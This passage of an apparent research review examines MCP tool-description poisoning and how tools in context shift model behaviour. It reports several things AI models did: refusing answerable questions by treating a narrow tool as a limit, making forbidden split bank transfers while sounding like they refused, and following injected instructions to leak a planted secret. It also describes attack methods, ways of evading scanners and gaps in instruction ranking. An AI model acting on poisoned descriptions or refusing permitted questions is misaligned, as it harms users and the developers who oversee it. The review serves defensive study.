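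The 36% figure is broader because it counts any call on a list of unsafe actions. It may include harmful calls to legitimate tools, but the paper does not report those separately. Each trial also ended after one selection, so a description had no chance to affect a later call to a different tool. The study is therefore good evidence that small changes in a description alter a model's choice of tools, but weak evidence about the effect of uncalled tools.

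The paper reports that asking the models to reason step by step raised the share of blocked attacks, for instance from 68% to 75% with GPT-5.3. With all defences on, models selected the malicious tool in 7% of trials when told to reason and in 11% when given a plain request. But longer chains of reasoning led to more unsafe calls. The researchers suggest that intermediate steps give the model a chance to check a tool, while a longer chain gives the malicious wording more opportunity to influence the model. They did not run a test to separate these two effects.

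The finding about longer chains agrees with the Qwen3 results, but the finding about prompts does not. However, telling a model to think step by step is different from switching on a mode that its developer trained into it. It is too early to recommend either more or less reasoning as a defence.

### Newer models

The newest models in MCPTox date from 2025, and their developers have since released several generations of replacements. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, published in November 2026, reports tests from July of that year on 18 models, including some that were recent at the time. The researchers ran each model through 45 attack scenarios in each of 12 software setups (11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain interface). This gave 9,720 combinations, of which 9,215 produced a usable result.

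The experiment used working tools. One server offered five legitimate tools for handling files and making web requests, and another supplied the malicious text. The researchers planted a fake secret in a file and set up a web server to act as the attacker. Most successful attacks got the model to read the secret file or make a tool call containing the attacker's address.

With no framework checking the descriptions, 22.9% of attacks succeeded overall. A second complete run gave an overall rate within 0.1 points of the first. The differences between models were very large:

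| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

These percentages are not rates for uncalled tools. The paper's breakdown of the 2,113 successful attacks makes a rough estimate possible:

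| What the model did | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Called one of the malicious server's own tools with the attacker's address | 1,067 |
| Contacted the attacker's server through a legitimate web tool | 742 |
| Read the secret file without any network contact | 290 |
| Called a tool that the scenario did not allow | 14 |

The attacker's server received a request through a legitimate tool in 742 trials, or about 8% of the usable results. The request contained the secret in 255 of those trials. Including the file reads raises the 8% to about 11%.

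That estimate could be off in either direction. The model may also have called a malicious tool in some of the 742 trials. In some of the 1,067, it may have misused a legitimate file tool before sending the file's contents to the malicious server. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so it is harder to tell which server's tool the model meant to call. Some scenarios also put the malicious text in a tool's output, which the model reads only after a call.

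The only scenario labelled as shadowing succeeded in 13.9% of trials. One scenario is too few to represent all shadowing attacks, especially since MCPTox showed that results depend heavily on wording.

### Have models become more resistant?

Some newer models resist these attacks better. Anthropic's three newest models in the July test all had rates below 2%, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models also recognise attacks far more often than the models in MCPTox did. In 530 trials, Claude Opus 4.8 gave 223 explicit refusals that mentioned the poisoned description.

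In four of the ten trials in which Claude Sonnet 5 complied, it identified the text as a prompt injection before making the harmful call. Claude Fable 5's very low attack success rate excludes trials in which the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model wrote anything. Counting all of those trials as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, though a blocked request is not really a success for the attacker.

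Newer models are not always safer. Mistral Large 3 was about twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2, at 43.7% against 21.6%. The July results don't support a general rule that more capable models are easier to attack, as MCPTox suggested, or that they are harder to attack. The researchers think the developer's investment in safety training matters most, but they note that their scenarios use published techniques. A model may have seen similar attacks in training and still be vulnerable to new ones.

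DeepSeek-R1's results show why rates from different experiments shouldn't be compared directly. It had one of the highest attack success rates in MCPTox, 70.9%, and one of the lowest in the July 2026 study, 3.6%. The attacks, tools and scoring all differed, and the two experiments may have used different versions of the model. The later study also didn't measure how well each model completed the same tasks without an attack, so a model could have scored low because it was too bad at using tools to carry out the attacker's instructions.

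### Does the host make a difference?

Nine of the 12 setups had overall success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, so the choice of framework generally mattered much less than the choice of model. *Weighing the Envelope* cites another study in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety. Individual models varied more than these averages. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate, for example, varied by 36.5 points across the same nine setups.

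Three frameworks, including Smolagents and Pydantic AI, had unusual rates for technical reasons. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, had the highest rate, 34.4%. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6%, largely because it rejects a server whose tool has the same name as an existing one, so the attack failed in those trials before the model read anything.

AG2 had the lowest attack success rate, 4.6%, but the models running in it may have been no harder to steer. They still wrote malicious calls, which the framework rarely completed. The study counts a call that never leaves the framework as a failed attack, even though the description has already changed what the model wrote. AG2's success rate is therefore a better measure of the harm an attacker could do than of the description's influence on the model.

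### Developers' own tests

More recent figures from the developers cover prompt injection in general. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's tests. The article lists emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses as routes for such attacks, but not tool descriptions.

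Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the later Claude Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attacks succeeded in 129 web browser scenarios.

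These results suggest that the leading models have become harder to manipulate with text from outside sources. Tool descriptions still need to be tested separately, because an attack that fails elsewhere may work in a tool description with suitable wording.

### Malicious descriptions in circulation

All of these rates assume that the user has already connected a malicious server. There is much less evidence on how often that happens. In mid-2025, Li and Gao collected data on 67,057 servers from six public registries, the catalogues where users look for MCP servers. They ran a scanning program on the servers from four of the registries and found 18 with suspicious tool descriptions.

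The real number may have been higher. In the July 2026 study, a simple scanner that checked for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length missed 25 of the 45 attack scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they mentioned another tool on the same server. Legitimate developers include such mentions to help the model choose between similar tools, so a scanner cannot treat every one as an attack.

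## Can a tool change what a model says when nothing is called?

The experiments described so far counted tool calls. Until recently, the main evidence that a description can change a written answer without a call was AMZPRO, the 2023 plugin that led ChatGPT to reply in English. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) provided much stronger evidence by showing that some models stop answering easy questions once their context contains a tool they don't need. The tools in that study were harmless, so it is direct evidence only of the effect of a tool's presence, and indirect evidence of what a malicious author could make a model write.

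### The same question, with and without a tool

The test covers ten subjects, each with one tool and 50 pairs of questions. One question in each pair needs the tool. The other is on the same subject, but the tool can't answer it, and a model should be able to answer it from its training. For example, the weather tool looks up current conditions, so it is needed for a question about the weather in Paris right now but not for one about which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

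Paturi and colleagues asked six models the 500 questions that need no tool, once with no tool and once with the tool's description in the context. They didn't tell the models to use the tool or to avoid it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models, judged whether each response contained the correct answer.

The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without a tool and 63.5% with a tool in the context. In the table, an answer is "lost" if the model got the question right without the tool and wrong with it.

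| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool in context | Answers lost | Trials with a tool call | Lost without a call (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 380 | 39 | 341 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 202 | 97 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 171 | 130 | 41 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 0 | 80 | 0 |
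| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 289 | 380 | 0 |

The tool barely affected two models. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 1.2 points lower, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast got every question right with the tool present. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three Gemini models, lost about a third of its correct answers, so general ability doesn't predict the size of the effect.

### Answers lost without a call

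A lower score doesn't prove that the description alone caused the drop. The model may have called the tool, received something useless and then given a bad answer. Paturi and colleagues report how many answers each model lost and how often it called the tool, but not how many of the lost answers involved a call.

The two totals still give a minimum for the number of answers lost without a call. Flash-Lite lost 380 answers and called the tool in 39 of its 500 trials. Even if all 39 calls were on questions it then got wrong, it lost the other 341 answers without calling the tool. The last column of the table applies the same subtraction to every model. Across all six, at least 489 of the 1,056 lost answers, or 46%, involved no call. The true number is probably higher, because the subtraction counts every call as if it came with a lost answer, and Grok made 80 calls without losing any answers.

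For Llama 3.3 70B, the subtraction gives no useful minimum. Llama lost 289 answers but called the tool in 380 trials, so a call could have accompanied every loss. Its fall from 94.8% to 38.0% therefore doesn't show that an uncalled tool had any effect. Llama may just handle tools badly. On the questions that needed the tool, it called the tool every time but answered correctly in only 35.0% of trials.

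Other research suggests why a model might call a tool it has no use for. According to *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026), models tend to call an irrelevant tool when details in the request fit the tool's parameters. For example, a model may look up a PlayStation game with a tool that covers only Nintendo Switch games, because the tool has a parameter for the game's title. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) attributes unnecessary calls partly to models misjudging what they already know. Either could explain some of Llama's calls.

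### Why the answers went missing

One of Flash-Lite's failures concerned the anemometer, an instrument for measuring wind speed. Flash-Lite identified it correctly when it had no tool. With the weather tool in its context, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

Paturi and colleagues think some models treat a tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. As evidence, they point out that models lost the most answers where the tool's function was closest to the question. One tool calculated definite integrals, which come out as numbers, while the questions asked for indefinite integrals, which come out as formulas. The six models' median score was 37% on those questions, compared with 91% on questions about measurement.

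The researchers then added a four-sentence instruction to the system prompt and repeated the whole experiment. It told the model that tools are optional and don't limit its general knowledge, and that it should answer directly when no tool suits the question. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after this change.

| Model | Questions that need no tool | Questions that need the tool |
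|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4% → 64.4% | 78.8% → 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% → 93.8% | 98.6% → 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% → 93.4% | 95.4% → 86.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6% → 95.2% | 84.6% → 79.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0% → 97.6% | 86.0% → 85.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% → 83.6% | 35.0% → 87.2% |

On the questions that need no tool, the average rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, about 70% of the way back to the score without tools. But four of the six models did worse on questions that do need the tool. GPT-OSS called the tool in only 72.4% of those trials, down from 94.4%. The average for those questions still rose because the other two models, Flash-Lite and Llama, did much better.

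Paturi and colleagues take this success as support for their explanation, and it does fit. But the instruction also told the models to answer instead of refusing, which could overcome a reluctance to answer whatever its cause. The success is therefore better evidence about how to restore the missing answers than about why they went missing.

### How far to trust the result

The researchers ran each question only once per condition and report no confidence intervals. Random variation can't explain the overall drop, because models that often got such questions wrong by chance would not have scored 98.2% without the tool. But the small changes may be noise. GPT-OSS, for example, newly missed 14 questions but correctly answered 8 that it had previously got wrong.

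The study has other limits:

- Each context contained a single tool, whereas a real assistant may have dozens. A model might be less inclined to treat one narrow tool as the limit of its job if it has many others.
- Four of the ten subjects repeat some questions, so they contain less independent evidence than their 50 pairs suggest.
- All six models date from 2025 or earlier.
- The scoring records whether an answer was correct. It doesn't separate declining to answer from answering wrongly.

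The researchers also tested models that had already used the tool correctly earlier in the conversation. The models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers lost in the first test, but lost another 232 that they had kept in that test. These runs provide little evidence about uncalled tools, since a tool had already run. They do show that many individual answers can change while the overall score changes little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only 2.4 points, although it recovered 74 answers and lost 86 others.

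### Refusing harmful requests

Several groups have asked whether tools also make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B in a simulated bank. The bank's rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to avoid the cap. Each model handled the same requests both as a chatbot without tools and as an agent with a transfer tool. In one example, the chatbot refused to move $2,000, while the agent sent two payments of $1,000.

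With tools, Llama broke the rules in 12% to 85% of trials and Mistral in 0% to 76%, depending on how the request was framed. Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools causes the violations. But their main measure counts attempted or completed forbidden transfers, and a chatbot with no transfer tool can't attempt one. The paper describes such violations as "not applicable by design" in the chatbot condition. Part of the increase therefore results from how the comparison was designed.

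Comparing the text in both conditions would be fairer, but the researchers give rates of unsafe advice only for the chatbots. Those rates weren't all zero, even though the paper's abstract describes perfect compliance. Llama gave no unsafe advice, but Mistral gave it in 18% of the trials that involved arithmetic and 18% of those framed as emergencies. As an agent, Mistral also made forbidden transfers in 18% of the emergency trials. The two emergency figures measure different things, but there is no sign in them that tools made Mistral less safe in emergencies.

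The result is still somewhat informative, because an agent with a transfer tool could refuse to use it, and Llama often didn't, sometimes while producing text that sounded like a refusal. But every violation was a call to the transfer tool, so the experiment can't show what effect a tool has when it isn't called.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that Yu and colleagues never tested a model that could see tools but was told to answer in words. They added this condition in a test of eight open models, using requests from AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful tasks with matching tools. Refusal rates fell in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points. Without tools, a system prompt that encouraged the model to act as an agent made little difference.

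This result is of limited use because the two conditions were scored differently. When no tools were present, another language model judged the text of the reply. When tools were visible, the researchers checked only whether the model had called one of the harmful task's tools, so a model that gave harmful help in prose would not have counted as complying. The drop therefore consists of calls that models made after the researchers had told them to answer in words. It shows a change in what the models did, but it doesn't show whether their written answers also became more harmful.

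### Refusals in written answers

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) judged the models' written answers. They tested 11 models that accept both images and text, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on three collections of harmful requests with pictures. A typical request pairs a picture of someone picking a pocket with a question about how to do it. The models could use four tools to zoom in on the image, label its contents, read any text in it or run code.

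All 11 models refused less often with tools, on all three collections. The rate at which they failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo. The researchers then varied the set-up to find the cause.

| What they varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| Short prompts in place of long, structured ones | Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with short prompts and 4.2 points with structured ones |
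| A fake zoom tool that returned the original image | The failure rate was 34.2%, against 34.0% with a working zoom tool |
| The request and image repeated just before the final answer | Failures fell by 7.6% on average |
| The number of tool calls, for requests the model had refused without tools | Failures were close to zero with no calls and rose with each additional call |

Results with the fake zoom tool suggest that the content of a tool's output matters little. Takehi and colleagues think the request gets buried as tool outputs accumulate, which would explain why repeating the request helps.

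The results by number of calls are the most relevant to uncalled tools. A failure rate close to zero when the model called nothing would be only weak evidence that the mere presence of tools hardly affected its refusals. A model that decides at once to refuse has no reason to call a tool, so the trials without calls would consist mostly of refusals even if the tools had made the model less cautious overall.

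The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of being told to use them. Even the short prompt for models with tools included an instruction to use the tools, while the prompt for models without tools only included an instruction to answer questions.

### The refusal signal before the first word

Researchers can also look for an effect before the model writes anything. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, and call the average difference the *refusal direction*. How far a new request lies along that direction roughly measures how likely the model is to refuse it.

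Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured this signal in five open models immediately before the first word of output, when the model could not yet have called a tool. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three, one for plain chat, one with tools, and one with tools and added pressure. The signal was significantly weaker with tools in four of the models, and Llama 3.1 70B showed no clear change.

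In the version with tools and no added pressure, each model also made unsafe tool calls on between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat. In all five models, a weaker signal went with a higher chance of an unsafe call. But Llama still made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused in chat, so a weaker signal can't be the whole explanation.

To test whether the signal mattered, the researchers reset it to its level in plain chat.

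| Model | Unsafe calls that disappeared | Of these, replaced by a safe call | Of these, replaced by no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

All percentages are shares of the model's original unsafe calls. In most models, the reset prevented only a minority of unsafe calls, mainly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls a tool more than how safe its calls are.

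This helps reconcile the two studies. Takehi and colleagues saw almost no failures in trials without tool calls, while Gupta and colleagues found a change before any call could happen. Tools could weaken the refusal signal in every conversation but cause visible failures mainly when the model goes on to call one.

The internal measurements have the same weakness as the behavioural ones. Gupta and colleagues wrote their tool prompts to mention specific tools, while their chat prompts mentioned none. They acknowledge that they changed the prompts' wording and the availability of tools together, so they can't tell which caused the difference.

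Rodríguez and colleagues also found that a request's harmfulness was still easy to detect inside their models when tools were present. A classifier based on chat scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on requests with tools, while guessing would score 0.5. But with tools present, a request had to look more harmful before the models refused it.

### Would any added text do the same?

A tool description is extra text, and any extra text can change what a model does. So the losses might have little to do with tools.

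Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, apply this reasoning to their own results. They tested two versions of a Qwen model, one that reasons before acting and one that doesn't, on 309 computer tasks. The models could click through screenshots or call tools. In four applications, neither model called a tool, but adding tools to the context changed the success rates.

| Application | Reasoning version, without → with tools | Non-reasoning version, without → with tools |
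|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editor) | 60.8% → 67.7% | 57.7% → 34.6% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 6.7% → 10.7% | 6.7% → 4.0% |
| VLC (media player) | 24.7% → 40.0% | 27.1% → 16.5% |
| Chrome (web browser) | 64.3% → 68.6% | 62.9% → 54.3% |

Fan and colleagues exclude these applications when they count where tools helped or hurt because, they write, the changes without tool calls reflect "only prompt perturbation and run-to-run variance". That makes sense in a study of tool use, but a study of uncalled tools needs to measure the prompt perturbation.

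The reasoning version also improved in all four applications while the other version got worse in all four, a more regular pattern than chance alone would usually produce. VLC is the most informative case because tools could have handled 16 of its 17 tasks. However, the study measured completed computer tasks, not written answers, and had no control that added other text.

*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the tool-calling format by itself. Three models answered mathematical word problems and factual questions, all with distracting material mixed in. Writing the prompt in the tool-calling style, but providing no tools, lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 12.8 percentage points. The largest drop is much smaller than Flash-Lite's 76 points, so format alone is unlikely to explain that result.

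Any change to the context can also change individual answers in either direction. On one of Takehi and colleagues' collections, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped refusing 228 requests when it had tools but started refusing 96 others. The net change is far too large to be chance, but we can't attribute every one of the 228 changes to the tools.

The best check is a control with the same amount of unrelated text. Paturi and colleagues didn't include one, but their repair counts against the simplest version of the objection, because it added still more text and the answers came back. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) included this control. It measured how well the refusal signal separated harmful requests from harmless ones in three small open models, again on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

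| What the context contained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Plain chat with harmless text added to match the length of the tool version | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent instructions and tool descriptions in the usual structured format | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same, with the tool descriptions rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
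| The same, in the structured format but with made-up words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Extra length made only a small difference. Pan and colleagues attribute an average fall of 0.136 to the tool descriptions, but that figure includes the effect of a role description and general instructions, which they added first. The tool descriptions account for about 0.10 of the fall, still the largest share.

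The structured format caused most of the loss of separation. Rewriting the same information as plain text reversed much of that loss, while replacing the words with nonsense barely helped. An honest tool would therefore weaken the signal about as much as a malicious one, and a malicious author would gain little from careful wording.

This study also found, in one test, that the format of the descriptions changed what the model wrote. Before the agent could act, the same model had to answer yes or no when asked whether a request was unsafe. The researchers gave it the tool descriptions either in the structured format or as plain text, and kept the later steps the same.

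| Model | Harmful requests refused, structured format | Harmful requests refused, plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.4% | 57.4% |

The refusal rates cover the whole process, so they measure the verdicts only indirectly. But they suggest that uncalled tool descriptions can change a written safety judgement, at least in the smaller models. The result for GPT-5.4 mini was the opposite, so plain text isn't always safer.

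### Malicious descriptions and written answers

None of these studies used a malicious description, and no published experiment appears to have measured how such a description affects a model's written answer when the model calls no tool. AMZPRO remains the closest case.

Research on malicious descriptions has concentrated on actions. Wang and colleagues, in the MindGuard paper, and Jamshidi and colleagues both scored tool calls. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) covers descriptions that attract calls to a malicious tool, insert it after every other tool, or imitate a legitimate one, all of which require the model to call something. *MCPXKIT* (2025) considers a tool that the user never invokes, but the harm it describes is to how another tool runs.

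Studies in this literature do report misleading answers, but usually from causes other than tool descriptions. *Quantifying Conversation Drift in MCP via Latent Polytope* (2025) attributes them to false information in the data a tool retrieves, and associates malicious descriptions with leaks of private data. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, says that a poisoned description could make a model ignore safety guidelines, which might well affect its answers. The catalogue lists this threat without measuring it, and Trail of Bits likewise did not test its suggestion that a description could make a model recommend flawed code.

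The gap may have a practical cause. A program can check whether a model sent an email to the wrong address, but detecting a slanted summary or a subtle flaw in code takes a careful judge and many trials.

There is reason to expect that a malicious tool description would sometimes change a model's reply even when no tool is called. In MCPTox, malicious descriptions changed the arguments of another tool's call in almost half of the parameter-tampering trials. The model writes those arguments as text, and a model that changes an email address because a malicious description tells it to might also change a sentence in its reply. But in the same research, bare commands in tool descriptions almost never worked, and some newer models resisted nearly all known attacks on tool calls. The success rate can't be reliably estimated without a direct test.

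Paturi and colleagues' questions would suit such a test because the correct answers are known and most models give them reliably when no tool is present. A harmless tool description of the same length and format could serve as the control.

An attacker who only wanted to stop an assistant from answering questions on some subject might not need malicious instructions. Flash-Lite failed on about three-quarters of the questions when its context included only an ordinary description of a narrow tool. A reviewer checking that description for suspicious wording would find none.

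## Why do models act on tool descriptions, and why do some resist?

Models have to act on tool descriptions to use tools, so a malicious description can influence them. This doesn't explain why the same text works better in some places than in others, or why one model follows an instruction that another ignores. Researchers have pointed to the description's place in the context, gaps in how developers teach models to rank instructions, training for tool use, and models' general ability to follow instructions. Experiments show that wording, placement and the choice of model all matter. Explanations based on training are still mostly conjecture, because researchers have compared finished models and not the training methods behind them.

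### Descriptions have to influence the model

Some harmless tool descriptions have to affect how a model uses other tools. For example, a payment tool may work only after another tool has added up the basket, and its description has to include that requirement. A model that rejected every instruction about another tool would fail at ordinary tasks.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, measured how much the wording of a harmless description matters. In one test, open models answered multiple-choice questions about molecules, such as how many rings a molecule has, and could call tools that calculated the answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 called a tool in 50%, 64% and 94% of trials under three different descriptions of the same tools.

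Tool descriptions are supposed to change a model's behaviour, so an attacker doesn't need to find a fault in the model. But the same instruction can be more or less effective depending on where the model reads it.

### The same malicious text in different places

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) tested 10 open models three times on each of 98 attack cases. In each case, they put the same malicious instruction, with the same false justification, either in the user's message or in material from a tool. The model had the same tools either way. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool with the attacker's arguments.

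There were three groups of cases:

- In 50 cases, the description of a poisoned tool tells the model to misuse a legitimate tool, and the poisoned tool never runs. The paper calls this group tool poisoning.
- In 24 cases, one tool's description adds an instruction to the use of another tool. The paper calls this group cross-tool shadowing. In some of these cases, the user's request needs the tool with the malicious description. In others, that tool is a background rule that the user never invokes.
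- In the other 24 cases, the description is harmless and the malicious text is in the tool's output.

The evidence about uncalled tools comes from the 50 tool-poisoning cases. Some of the shadowing cases would also qualify, but the paper doesn't report them separately.

The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. Syed and Yasaei call a model *agent-native* if its developer advertises tool or agent use as a main goal of its training.

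| Model | Description, poisoned tool never runs | Same text in the user's message | Description, cross-tool shadowing | Tool output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent-native** | | | | |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.0% | 38.7% | 54.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 62.0% | 59.3% | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 54.7% | 88.0% | 36.1% | 19.4% |
| GLM 4.6 | 43.3% | 42.7% | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 42.7% | 73.3% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
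| **General** | | | | |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.7% | 95.3% | 79.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53.3% | 91.3% | 73.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 44.9% | 83.1% | 53.5% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.3% | 97.3% | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.0% | 83.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% |

The description of a tool that never ran changed every model's behaviour. When the researchers removed the malicious text but left the tools in place, no model made the malicious call. For seven of the ten models, the text worked less well in a description than in the user's message, as one would hope, since a user is entitled to decide where an email goes. GPT-OSS 120B was the clear exception, following the text far more often when it was in the description.

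Success rates depend heavily on the test cases. When Syed and Yasaei ran the same models on 379 cases from MCPTox, attacks succeeded between 1.8% and 20.8% of the time. They think the difference comes from MCPTox's realistic tools and names. The models ranked similarly on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.62, but with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.87.

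Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat tool descriptions as instructions and tool outputs as data. Attacks through descriptions (tool poisoning) succeeded 53.3% of the time against agent-native models and 46.0% against general ones. Attacks through outputs succeeded 6.7% and 16.7% of the time, respectively. Only Gemma was easier to attack through outputs than through descriptions.

However, these are different cases with different malicious texts. Even in the user's message, the texts written for outputs succeeded in only 35% of trials, compared with 75% for the tool-poisoning texts. Moving the text from the user's message to the tool lowered the success rate by a similar amount in both groups, 23 points for outputs and 26 for descriptions, though the outputs lost a larger share of their successes, about two-thirds against one-third. The conclusion may well be right, but the gap between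 53.3% and 6.7% exaggerates the effect of position.

In another test, the researchers presented the poisoned description as catalogue text about a tool the model could not call. The attack success rate dropped from 53.3% to 25.5% among agent-native models and from 46.1% to 26.3% among general models. Models seem to give a description more weight when they can use the tool, although the change also took the text out of the usual tool format, which may explain part of the drop. About a quarter of the attacks still worked, even though the model had no practical need for the description.

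**The system message.** Tool descriptions often sit in or near the system message, so a malicious one could have more influence if models trust that position. When Syed and Yasaei moved their malicious texts into the system message, the attacks succeeded in 49.7% of trials with agent-native models and 56.5% with general ones. Text from tools succeeded in about 41% of trials in both groups, so the researchers conclude that models give descriptions less authority than the system message.

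But the 41% includes tool outputs, which rarely worked. The rates for descriptions alone are about 52% and 50%. The paper doesn't give a comparable figure for the system message, so it's unclear whether descriptions or the system message has more influence. The user's message was the most effective position, at 52.5% and 77.7%, even though developers usually intend the system message to take priority. An instruction in the user's message may look like part of the task.

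### Placement matters without any attack

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the placement of a harmless tool's description had a large effect. They normally put the description immediately before the question. For three small models (Qwen3 8B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B), they also tried moving it into the system turn, which holds the system message.

The researchers asked every question in five wordings and recorded how often the model called a tool with each. After the move, the call rate for the most affected wording changed by 24 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model and the subject.

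The new position affected the models differently. Qwen3 8B went from calling a tool in 84% of the molecule trials to calling one in all of them. Llama's call rate varied more with the wording, and the gap between its highest and lowest rates grew from 22 to 52 percentage points.

The format of the description had a similar effect. Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B called a tool in 84%, 89% and 90% of trials when the molecule tools were described in plain text, and in every trial when the tools were provided in each model's built-in tool-calling format. On questions about financial tables, however, Mistral's call rate still varied between 28% and 90% depending on the wording, even with the built-in format.

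No one was attacking these models, so malicious wording can't explain the changes. The results concern calls to the tools in the description, so they show that placement can change how much a model uses a tool, but not how much placement changes the influence of a tool the model never calls.

A description's effect may also depend on when the model reads it. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies WebMCP, a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an AI agent. In the paper's attacks, a compromised script on the page adds a malicious tool or replaces a legitimate one. An attack succeeds if the model calls the malicious tool itself, which immediately sends data to the attacker.

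One of these attacks describes the malicious tool as a required step. It succeeded in 82% of trials when the tool appeared before any sensitive information had entered the context, in 62% when it appeared afterwards, and in 28% when it appeared just before the model's final action. Descriptions may have the most influence while a model is still planning, or the model may just have fewer chances to call a tool that appears late. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

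### Where do tool descriptions rank?

Developers train models to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. If that training leaves out tool descriptions, a model may not learn when to distrust them.

OpenAI publishes its intended ranking of instructions in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a "chain of command" settles conflicts between instructions from sources such as OpenAI, developers and users. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool outputs have no authority unless an instruction from a higher-ranked source gives them some.

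That list has no entry for tool descriptions, and two of the document's rules lead to opposite answers:

- A system or developer message lists the available tools, with documentation for each one. Ordinary text in such a message has the authority of OpenAI or the developer. Under this rule, a malicious description could outrank the user.
- Quoted text and structured data have no authority by default, whichever message they are in. This includes JSON, a common format for tool definitions. Under this rule, the model should treat a description as information and not as a command.

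Under the October 2025 version, models should also consider whether a tool is trustworthy before calling it. That check alone would not stop the email attack, because the model calls a trusted email tool. The version also includes a more relevant warning that a call through a reputable tool can still be risky if the destination seems unreliable. A model that applied this advice might question the attacker's address.

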